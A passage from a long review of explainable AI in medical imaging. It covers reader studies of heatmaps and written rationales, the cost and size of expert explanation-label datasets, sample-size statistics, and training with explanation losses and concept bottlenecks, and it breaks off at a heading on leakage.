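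### A second look at the same images

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) did find a significant gain in a later experiment. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the prediction and then with the prediction and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (P = 0.013, d = 0.29). If half of the images showed melanomas, one changed diagnosis would move a dermatologist's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, so the average gain would be less than half of one extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

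The dermatologists saw the explanations in the second round, when they had already diagnosed the same images once. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so the second look could have produced some or all of the gain. Greater agreement with the classifier may also have contributed. Among the 753 diagnoses with usable eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with the classifier 109 times in the first round and 95 in the second.

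The eye tracking recorded fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point. When dermatologists agreed with the classifier, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Dermatologists evidently looked harder when they disagreed. The increase with explanations is harder to interpret, because there was also more on the screen to look at. Experience made no clear difference to how much dermatologists benefited from explanations. The rank correlation between experience and improvement was −0.08 in this study and 0.20 in the 2023 study.

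The order of the readings is a more serious problem in the lung CT study by Nady and colleagues. Three radiologists judged 912 CT slices without heatmaps, then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster. One would expect both changes from people who had already seen the slices, and the study does not report a break between the readings.

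The effective sample is also much smaller than 912, because each patient contributed 38 slices with the same label. An accuracy of 96.7 percent means about 30 mistakes per radiologist, and 99.9 percent means about one. A radiologist could have corrected all of these mistakes by changing their opinion about a single patient.

The study also had no stage in which radiologists saw the model's prediction without a heatmap. If the heatmaps looked different for scans with and without cancer, they revealed the prediction too. One of the study's models classified 905 of 912 test slices correctly, so a radiologist who copied its predictions would have reached 99.2 percent accuracy. That model made so few errors that the experiment could hardly have detected over-reliance.

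A better design, with no extra reading, would have had each radiologist read half of the patients' images with heatmaps and the other half without, then swap the halves after several weeks. Familiarity with the images would then have improved results equally in both conditions. Until someone repeats the experiment this way, the improvement to 99.9 percent is not good evidence that heatmaps help radiologists.

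### When the model is wrong

An explanation could be useful even without raising average accuracy, if it helped clinicians catch the model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an early randomised test of this idea. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

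When clinicians used a standard model with image-based explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline. With a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. An explanation that exposes a model's shortcut is of little use if the clinician does not recognise the shortcut.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a model that was often wrong. In their study, 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They gave an answer, which they could change after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap and again after seeing the model's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. Such a change is called decision switching, and can be from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

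The model was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Nine examinations showed an abnormality, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been right just as often. The feedback still improved participants' accuracy overall, but not when the model was wrong, and not for students on abnormal examinations. Each participant saw only three examinations, and about 13 participants saw each examination, so the results depend heavily on a few images.

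Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment on mammograms, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The experimenters had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty heatmap method can't be the reason for this result.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

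Written rationales had a larger effect in a randomised experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without help. The other three saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the third saw a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

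Radiologists who saw a step-by-step rationale scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

However, the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90 percent of the time, so the extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The written steps still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model's output was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

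Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step rationales help radiologists notice errors. Their data support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time with the rationale and 63 to 80 percent of the time with the list, where the first item counted as the model's diagnosis. With a diagnosis alone, they followed a wrong one 25 to 31 percent of the time. The list seems to have made radiologists worse at rejecting errors, while the rationale left them about as good as with no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the rationale contained a mistake (94.0 percent) as when it did not (90.8 percent), so they were probably not checking the rationale closely.

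Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases and attributes look more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence for this is thin. In the largest experiment they cite, 118 participants who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to change the model's prediction. The main results concerned trust and satisfaction. In a study of 16 clinicians, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and seven others responded well to attributes, but the two studies had different designs.

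More detailed explanations do not necessarily help. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy fell as researchers added information about the tumour's location and the model's confidence.

### Why higher trust is no proof of quality

Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Neither is good in itself, because a clinician who trusts every prediction equally will accept wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

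In the 2023 melanoma study, explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, although accuracy hardly changed. The increase in trust correlated with how closely the system's explanations overlapped with the clinicians' own. Chanda and colleagues regard the higher trust as progress towards clinical use. But plausible explanations could lead clinicians to place the same trust in a flawed model, such as the classifier that relied on drains and was paired with a text generator.

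Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of output, the doctors often rated their understanding higher than it was. In another study in the review, ten clinicians accepted a model's predictions 86 percent of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect against such errors. Explanations helped in two of them, made matters worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one.

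Lower trust can be a good outcome. Participants in the radiography study trusted the model less at the end than at the beginning, which was reasonable because it was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. A more useful measure than average trust is the difference between how often clinicians follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones, and a good explanation should increase that difference.

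### Why the experiments are small

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. An experiment in which each clinician serves as their own control needs about 95 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the eye-tracking study (d = 0.29). With ten people, the effect would have to be more than three times as large to have the same chance of being detected. A null result from ten clinicians is therefore only weak evidence against a modest benefit from explanations.

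Some teams include their own members among the clinicians they test. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) reports a three-stage test on retinal photographs with six ophthalmologists, three of whom were authors of the paper. Authors who know what the model is supposed to do may use its explanations differently from other doctors.

Experiments with lay people can be far larger than those with clinicians. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) recruited 4,302 people online to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. Few people outside medicine could classify the scans themselves.

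Reader experiments and datasets with explanation labels are both small because they need many hours from specialists who could otherwise be treating patients. They also compete for the same specialists, since a dermatologist who has outlined the signs of melanoma in a set of test images can no longer serve as a fresh reader of those images.

Participants in the gestational age study took about 18 seconds per image in the two stages with the model. At that speed, 95 clinicians who each read 65 images three times would need about 93 hours in total to test one kind of explanation for one model. Three readings of every example in CheXTemporal would take a similar amount of time, between 75 and 150 hours.

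## What do expert explanation labels cost, and how many exist?

Diagnosis labels for chest X-rays are cheap because software can extract them from reports that hospitals have already paid for. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and Pertusa, 2019) collected more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients, which radiologists at one Spanish hospital had reported on between 2009 and 2017. According to Rafferty and Rajan, people reviewed 27 percent of the annotations. Software produced the labels for MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images from a Boston hospital.

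The labeling software makes mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that it recorded as a case of pneumonia, although the report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Developers accept some errors like this because another 10,000 labels cost almost nothing.

An explanation label usually requires a specialist to look at the image again. Reports contain no outlines, and according to *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025), they don't routinely record attributes such as a nodule's shape and texture. For CheXTemporal, the dataset of paired X-rays, Prakash and colleagues had a language model read pairs of reports and state how each finding had changed, which produced 282,214 labels. Their radiologists, working from the images, produced only 1,787. The automatic set also includes 168,140 marked regions, but these cover whole parts of the anatomy,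 such as the lower left lung, and don't trace the disease.

### Minutes, hours and money

CheXTemporal's radiologists estimated that labeling each finding took 1 to 2 minutes, including drawing the boxes, but nobody timed them. Tracing an exact outline probably takes longer than drawing a box. The public part of CheXlocalize has 643 outlines on 234 X-rays, so even at 1 to 2 minutes per outline, one radiologist would need 11 to 21 hours to trace them all.

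Spoken rationales take longer. The radiologists who recorded their reasoning for Sharma and colleagues spent a median of 5.3 minutes (mean 6.9) on each one. The median was 4.8 minutes for normal X-rays and 6.4 for fractures. Experience made little difference, with medians of 5.0 minutes for staff radiologists and 4.6 to 5.9 for residents.

A specialist can label attributes by ticking items on a list. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) had a dermatologist choose from 48 attributes, such as "ulcer" and "scale", for each of 3,886 skin photographs. They don't report how long this took, but at an assumed minute per photograph, it would have taken about 65 hours.

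Suppose a developer wants rationales for 1,000 X-rays from three radiologists each, and allows five minutes for each rationale:

$$1{,}000 \times 3 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 15{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 250 \text{ hours}.$$

That is about six weeks of full-time work for one specialist. A budget should use the mean time per case, because a few very slow cases add a lot to the total without affecting the median. The plan comes to 345 hours using the mean of 6.9 minutes, compared with 265 hours using the median of 5.3 minutes.

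Dataset papers seldom report how much experts were paid, so the dollar cost is harder to estimate. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, 250 hours would cost $37,500 and 345 hours would cost $51,750. Each additional $50 an hour would add $12,500 to the cost of 250 hours.

These sums count every reading as a usable label, but Wei and colleagues needed 3,000 readings for a benchmark of 200 X-rays, or 15 per image kept. They had hoped the language model's suggested lists of findings would save the radiologists time, but the majority did not fully accept the list for 619 of the 1,000 X-rays. Correcting a list may still be faster than writing one, but the study doesn't compare the two.

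Shorter lists of attributes might also save time. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, combined four skin datasets totaling 20,411 records and removed attributes step by step. They found that a fairly small but varied set was enough to sort the images into nine broad diagnostic groups. The other attributes can still be useful for explanations. A burrow, the tunnel that a scabies mite digs in the skin, may add little to a nine-way classification but is the best reason a dermatologist could give for diagnosing scabies.

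### The datasets

The table below lists some of the main datasets with explanation labels for chest X-rays, lung CT scans and skin images. Several need a short introduction:

- Derm7pt has seven attributes that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma.
- VinDr-CXR, which Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *VinDr-CXR*, released, has radiologists' boxes for 22 findings on X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals.
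- REFLACX and Eye Gaze record where radiologists looked while they read X-rays.
- The melanoma set is the one that Chanda and colleagues used to train their explainable classifier.

Some counts are uncertain. Jalaboi (2022) gives 554 images for DermXDB, the set of skin photographs that eight dermatologists labelled, but the later benchmark by Jalaboi and colleagues gives 524. The PadChest-GR figure is the number of X-ray studies that *Step-CoT* (2026) took from it, so the full set is at least that large. A dash marks a missing count.

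| Dataset | Images | Patients | Experts | Readers per image | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXlocalize, public set | 234 | 200 | 2 | one set of outlines | 643 outlines |
| DermXDB | 524 | – | 8 | 8 | attributes and their outlines |
| Derm7pt | 1,011 | – | – | – | 7 attributes |
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 CT scans | at most 1,018 | – | up to 4 | nodule outlines, 8 attributes |
| Eye Gaze | 1,083 | – | 1 | 1 | eye movements |
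| CheXTemporal, expert part | 1,497 examples | 197 | 8 | 1, sometimes 2 | 3,420 boxes, change over time |
| REFLACX | 2,616 | – | 5 | – | eye movements |
| PadChest-GR | at least 3,230 | – | – | 2 | boxes for report sentences |
| Melanoma set | 3,611 | – | 14 | at least 2 | attributes and their regions |
| SkinCon | 3,886 | – | 1, plus checkers | 1 | 48 attributes |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | – | 17 | 3 | boxes |
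| CheXthought | 50,312 | 18,046 | 501 | 2 to 36 | 103,592 rationales |

Most datasets in the table have fewer than 4,000 images, scans or examples. The main exceptions are VinDr-CXR and CheXthought. VinDr-CXR is large partly because its labels are simple boxes.

### Patients and images

A dataset can have far more images than distinct nodules or patients. Gallée and colleagues cut 27,379 small images of nodules out of LIDC-IDRI, an average of at least 27 per scan, and many of these images show the same nodule as another image. CheXTemporal's 1,497 examples come from 197 patients, an average of about 7.6 per patient.

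If a heatmap misses a nodule on one slice, it will probably miss it on the next slice too. Suppose each patient contributes $m$ images, and the results for two images of the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ images give about as much information about an average score as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

images of different patients. The lung CT study by Nady and colleagues tested 912 slices, 38 from each of 24 patients. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 47 independent images. If all the slices of a patient gave the same result, they would be worth only 24.

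Researchers also need to know which images belong to the same patient when they divide a dataset for training and testing. If slices of one nodule end up in both parts, a network can score well by recognising that nodule. Gallée and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images together. This is impossible with VinDr-CXR, which has no patient identifiers. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* therefore used the dataset's own split of 15,000 training and 3,000 test images and did not split the training images further.

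### How much a small test set can show

The public part of CheXlocalize has only eight X-rays with a pneumothorax, as Sadanandan and Behzadan report. If a heatmap's highest point falls inside the radiologist's outline on four of them, the hit rate is 50 percent, but the heatmap method could be much better or worse than that on other patients. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. With $\hat p$ for the observed hit rate, $n$ for the number of positive images and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

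$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a hit rate of about 50 percent, the intervals are:

| Positive images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 22% to 78% |
| 33 | 34% to 66% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 125 | 41% to 59% |
| 385 | 45% to 55% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many images. The same public set has only one lung lesion, so the hit rate for lung lesions can only be 0 or 100 percent. One hit out of one gives a confidence interval from 21 to 100 percent.

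Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the findings with 33 to 125 positives as well powered. That is reasonable for their own test for a large gap between real and shuffled heatmaps on the same images. But 33 positives are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, since the interval is 32 percentage points wide.

Members of the CheXTemporal team checked the language model's labels against 55 pairs of CheXpert reports and found no errors in how it described the changes. But the 95 percent interval for its accuracy has a lower bound of 93.5 percent, so as many as one label in 15 could be wrong.

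### Comparing two heatmap methods

Suppose one heatmap method has a true hit rate of 50 percent and another has 60 percent. A developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each method is tested on different images, the number of positives needed per method is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4\,\big]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385.$$

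In the public CheXlocalize set, about one X-ray in 29 shows a pneumothorax. At that rate, finding 385 positives would require about 11,300 X-rays for each method.

Running both methods on the same images can reduce this number a great deal. Some findings are easy to locate and others are hard, and in an unpaired test one method may happen to get more of the easy ones. In a paired test, both methods face the same images. Suppose the results on 100 positives are:

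| | New method hits | New method misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method hits** | 45 | 5 |
| **Old method misses** | 15 | 35 |

On the same 100 images, the old method has 50 hits and the new one has 60. The two methods have the same result on 80 images, so those don't help show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 20, of which the new method alone hits 15 and the old method alone hits 5. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 16 percent, which is not significant. Sharma and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare models on the same X-rays.

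With $d$ for the share of images on which the methods differ, a paired comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - 0.1^2}\big)^2}{0.1^2}$$

positives to detect the same 10-point difference. For $d = 0.2$, as in the table, that is 155. If a hit by one method said nothing about whether the other would hit, $d$ would be 0.5 and the developer would need about 390. Even then, the pairing would save half the labels, because both methods could use the same 390 images.

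Pairing doesn't make either hit rate more precise. It is also impossible when a developer compares a new method with a published score from a different set of images, unless someone reruns the old method on the same images as the new one.

### Rare findings

In a random sample of patients, most labels go to common findings. The main part of SkinCon has 3,230 photographs, of which 2,139 show redness and only five show a burrow. At that rate, finding 50 photographs with a burrow would mean labelling about 32,000. Of the 48 attributes, 22 appear in at least 50 photographs in this part, and eight appear in fewer than ten.

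Researchers often merge rare findings or leave them out. *CheXlocalize* excluded fractures because its test set had fewer than ten examples. VinDr-CXR has boxes for 22 findings, and *CXR-RefineDet* merges eight of them into a class called "other lesions" because each had few images. A detector trained on that class can detect one of these eight findings but can't identify which one.

A better remedy is to search existing reports for the rare finding and send only the matching images to the experts. Wei and colleagues chose their X-rays this way and then prioritized less common findings, but hiatal hernia and enlarged lymph nodes still appeared in fewer than ten of the final cases. Searching reports also misses X-rays on which the original radiologist overlooked the finding, so the selected examples will tend to be more obvious.

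### More images or more readers?

At five minutes per reading, 250 hours is enough for 3,000 readings. A developer can use them on many images with one reader each or on fewer images with several readers each. The table is based on the assumptions that 10 percent of the images show the finding of interest and that the hit rate is 50 percent.

| Readers per image | Images | Positives | 95% interval |
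|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 44% to 56% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 150 | 42% to 58% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 6 | 500 | 50 | 37% to 63% |

The table leaves out the errors of individual readers, which extra readings would help to average out. Including them doesn't change the order. Let $\sigma_I^2$ be the variance of the score between images, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between readers of the same image, $N$ the total number of readings and $r$ the number of readers per image. If the readers' errors are independent, the variance of the average score is

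$$\frac{r\,\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}.$$

The first term grows with every additional reader per image, and the second stays the same however the developer divides the readings. One reader per image is therefore the best choice for estimating an average.

The assumption of independent errors fails if one person reads every image. A radiologist who always draws boxes that are too large will do so on all 3,000 images, and adding more won't correct the bias. Dividing the images among several radiologists reduces the problem without adding any readings. But with only one reader per image, it's still impossible to measure how much experts disagree.

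DermXDB and SkinCon took a similar amount of labelling work. For DermXDB, eight dermatologists made about 4,200 readings of 524 photographs, while SkinCon's main labeller read 3,886 photographs once each. DermXDB can be used to measure how well dermatologists agree, but it has few images of each disease. SkinCon is much larger, but it depends mostly on one person's judgment.

Other dermatologists independently labelled 956 of the photographs, and Daneshjou and colleagues report 94 percent agreement. But in a sample of 323 photographs, the main labeller ticked an average of about three of the 48 attributes. If the 94 percent counts every box on the form, a dermatologist who left the form blank would have agreed about 93 percent of the time, so the figure would be weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

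One dermatologist labelled all 3,611 images in the melanoma set, and 13 others each labelled 200 to 300 lesions. Every lesion therefore has a second reading. But Chanda and colleagues kept every attribute that any reader chose, so the habits of the dermatologist who labelled every image affect the whole dataset.

For most projects, a mixed design makes the best use of experts' time. Several experts divide the training images so that each image is read once, and a second expert rereads a few hundred to measure agreement. The test images get several readings each, because there are fewer of them and every later model is judged on them. CheXTemporal follows the first part of this plan. Three radiologists read every VinDr-CXR image, and the team spent extra time on the test set, where, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical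 images*, two senior radiologists settled any disagreements.

### Shortages that money can't easily fix

The number of specialists is limited regardless of budget. Jalaboi and colleagues cite a forecast that the world will be short of about ten million health professionals by 2030. Eye tracking narrows the pool further because it requires special equipment and radiologists who can travel to it, which helps explain why Eye Gaze has one reader and REFLACX has five. Sharma and colleagues had readers trace the image with a cursor in an ordinary web browser, which let them recruit 501 readers in 71 countries. Only 222 were staff radiologists, and most of the others were still in training.

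Privacy rules limit which images experts can label and what researchers can do with them afterwards. Before releasing VinDr-CXR, its team deleted personal information from the files, erased text from the images and checked the results by hand. Without patient identifiers, researchers can't make the patient-by-patient split that a fair test requires. CheXpert's altered dates keep a patient's X-rays in the right order but hide the time between them, so a researcher can't tell whether a patch of pneumonia cleared in two days or two months.

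Most large X-ray collections come from a single hospital or health system, which also limits the explanation labels added to them. CheXthought's readers come from all over the world, but its images, like those in CheXlocalize, all come from CheXpert and therefore from Stanford. Adding readers can show how radiologists in other countries reason about these images, but not how disease looks in their patients or on their equipment. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that identified which of the public collections an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy, so a network can easily exploit the differences between collections.

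Skin datasets have a similar gap. Derm7pt has no dark skin tones. SkinCon's designers chose sources that include them, but only 467 (13 percent) of the 3,690 photographs in its main part showed dark brown or black skin, before the designers removed unusable ones. If an attribute with 50 examples were spread evenly, only six or seven would be on dark skin, too few to test whether a model recognises it there. Examples on light skin are a poor substitute, because redness, the most common attribute in SkinCon, can look purple or brown on dark skin. To fill this gap, developers need photographs of more patients with dark skin before they need more hours from dermatologists.

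## How do models learn from expert explanation labels?

Developers can use explanation labels for training as well as for testing. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Ordinarily the loss measures only errors in the diagnosis. Explanation supervision adds a second term, which grows as the explanation departs from the expert's:

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

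The developer chooses λ, which sets how much diagnostic accuracy training may give up for a closer match with the expert. Suppose training could produce either of two networks, one with a diagnosis loss of 0.30 and an explanation loss of 0.80, and the other with losses of 0.35 and 0.30. With λ = 0.05, their total losses are 0.340 and 0.365, so training favours the first network, which diagnoses better. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.70 and 0.50, so training favours the second, which explains better. Because the two losses measure different things, λ has no natural scale, and a λ of 10 in one study may give explanations less influence on training than a λ of 1 in another.

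### Pushing the heatmap towards the outline

Write $G_p$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, between 0 and 1, and $E_p$ for the expert's region, which is 1 inside and 0 outside. Two common explanation losses are the Dice loss and a penalty on heatmap weight outside the region:

$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_p G_p E_p}{\sum_p G_p + \sum_p E_p}, \qquad L_{\text{outside}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p G_p E_p}{\sum_p G_p}.$$

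Take an image of four pixels in which the radiologist has outlined the first two:

| Heatmap | Dice loss | Outside penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The heatmap 1, 1, 1, 0 covers the whole outline and one extra pixel. Its Dice loss is 1 − (2 × 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.20, which is better than that of the heatmap that marks a single outlined pixel. But its outside penalty is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, which is worse than the single-pixel heatmap's penalty of 0.

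The Dice loss suits a careful outline, because a good heatmap should fill the outline. A box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so a network trained to fill the box would learn to highlight that tissue too. The outside penalty avoids this, but it is also zero for a heatmap that marks only a healthy corner of the box.

#### A comparison of explanation losses

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) tested the outside penalty on VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese X-rays with radiologists' boxes. They set up a yes-or-no task for each of seven common findings, with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive X-rays per task and as many negative ones. For each task, they trained a DenseNet-121 with the diagnosis loss alone and with seven versions of the penalty, at weights from 0.25 to 1. They report 224 models in all.

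Median accuracy hardly changed as the guidance weight increased. The mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out, so stronger guidance evidently hurt some of the models. In the one training run the paper follows closely, for pleural effusion, guidance lowered the best validation accuracy by about 1 percent. The ordinary networks had broad heatmaps that touched most of the radiologists' boxes, but much of their intensity fell outside them.

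With a heavier penalty, more of the heatmaps' total value fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps reached fewer boxes. A third measure, the share of the top-ranked half of the pixels that lies inside the boxes, also fell. Faruqui and Dubey describe a trade-off between broad and concentrated heatmaps. That trade-off doesn't explain the fall in the third measure, because the penalty in their formula is exactly one minus that share, so weighting it more heavily should normally raise the share. The formula also turns each pixel into a 0 or a 1 before counting. A tiny change in the network's weights almost never flips a pixel, so training couldn't use this penalty to adjust the weights. The program they ran probably differs from the printed formula.

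The seven versions differ in which quantity Grad-CAM takes the gradient of. One uses the score for the disease alone. The other six use the difference between "disease" and "no disease", measured in scores or probabilities, and take it unchanged, as an absolute value or squared. Faruqui and Dubey conclude that the squared difference in scores gives the best heatmaps and that probabilities work less well.

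The chain rule casts doubt on this ranking. With two classes, the difference in probabilities depends only on $d$, the difference in scores, so each of the six quantities is some function $s(d)$. Its gradient with respect to a feature map cell $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A} = s'(d)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial A}.$$

The factor $s'(d)$ is the same for every cell in the image, and rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 cancels any positive factor. All six versions therefore produce the same heatmap and the same penalty on a diseased X-ray that the network classifies correctly. When the network misses the disease, the squared and unsigned versions make the factor negative, so the heatmap marks evidence against the disease. Apart from such cases, only rounding errors or chance can make the six versions' results differ, so the choice among them probably matters less than the paper suggests.

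#### One heatmap for each finding

An X-ray often shows several findings at once. Suppose a patient has an enlarged heart and fluid beside the right lung. If a developer merges the experts' boxes for both findings into one region, the model receives no penalty when its heatmap for "fluid" falls on the heart.

Faruqui and Dubey published a remedy in *Learning from the Right Regions* (October 2026). Their method computes a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each finding present in the image and compares it only with the boxes for that finding. It keeps heatmap values of at least 0.5 and penalises the share that falls outside the boxes. It averages the penalties within each finding, then across findings, so that common findings don't dominate.

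They split 15,000 VinDr-CXR images into 12,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, and trained one convolutional network (EfficientNet-B1) and three transformers to recognise 14 findings. The table gives the average share of each heatmap's total value inside the correct boxes, and the F1 score for the diagnoses.

| Network | Inside boxes, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | F1, λ = 0 | F1, λ = 1 |
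|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Most of the improvement came with the smallest weight, and for ViT-B/32 the smallest weight did better than the largest. F1 is a better guide to diagnosis here than accuracy, because 1,060 of the 1,500 test images showed none of the findings. A model that always reported no findings would therefore get every label right on 70.7 percent of the test images. ViT-B/16 reached 71.5 percent without guidance and 73.6 percent with it.

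Faruqui and Dubey trained each network once per setting, so the small changes in F1 may be chance, but the changes in the heatmaps are far too large to be. The study includes no network trained on merged boxes, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the findings separate. Guidance helped least where the box was much smaller than one heatmap cell, as with pleural thickening.

Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM for both training and testing. They acknowledge that the higher scores alone do not show that its heatmaps are faithful, or even that they agree with those from other methods.

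### Training on attributes

Write $g$ for the first part of a concept bottleneck model, which scores the attributes in an image $x$, and $f$ for the second part, which derives the diagnosis, so the output is $f(g(x))$. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted ordinary networks to this design by resizing one layer to have one unit per attribute. They compared three ways of training it:

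- Independent training fits $g$ to the experts' attribute labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the diagnoses with the experts' attribute labels as its input.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the diagnoses with the scores from $g$ as its input.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, using the diagnosis loss plus λ times the attribute loss.

As λ approaches zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer doesn't have to represent the attributes. When λ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

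Koh and colleagues tested these methods on grading osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten attributes such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Using the attributes therefore did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use them to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, the attributes captured less of the information needed to identify the bird. The error rate was 24 percent with sequential training, 20 percent with joint training and 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

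#### Correcting an attribute

Since the diagnosis depends on the attribute scores, a clinician can change a score and see the diagnosis change. The X-ray in the first section had scores of 0.9 for "lung edge visible", 0.8 for "no lung markings beyond the edge" and 0.1 for "heart pushed to one side". Suppose $f$ multiplies these scores by 3, 2 and 1, adds the products and subtracts 2.9. The result is 1.5, which converts to the same 82 percent for pneumothorax as before. If the radiologist recognises the supposed lung edge as a fold of skin and sets that score to 0, the result falls to −1.2, or 23 percent. Setting the second score to 0 as well lowers it to 6 percent.

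On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted attributes with the radiologists' values. Replacing two attributes reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, because its second part had learned from experts' values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing attributes made the grades slightly worse. Training had put so little weight on the attributes that the units no longer represented them well, so the second part could not use the correct values.

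These experiments assume that whoever corrects the model knows the right answer. A clinician who shares the model's mistake would not help, and one who overrules a correct score would do harm.

#### Leakage

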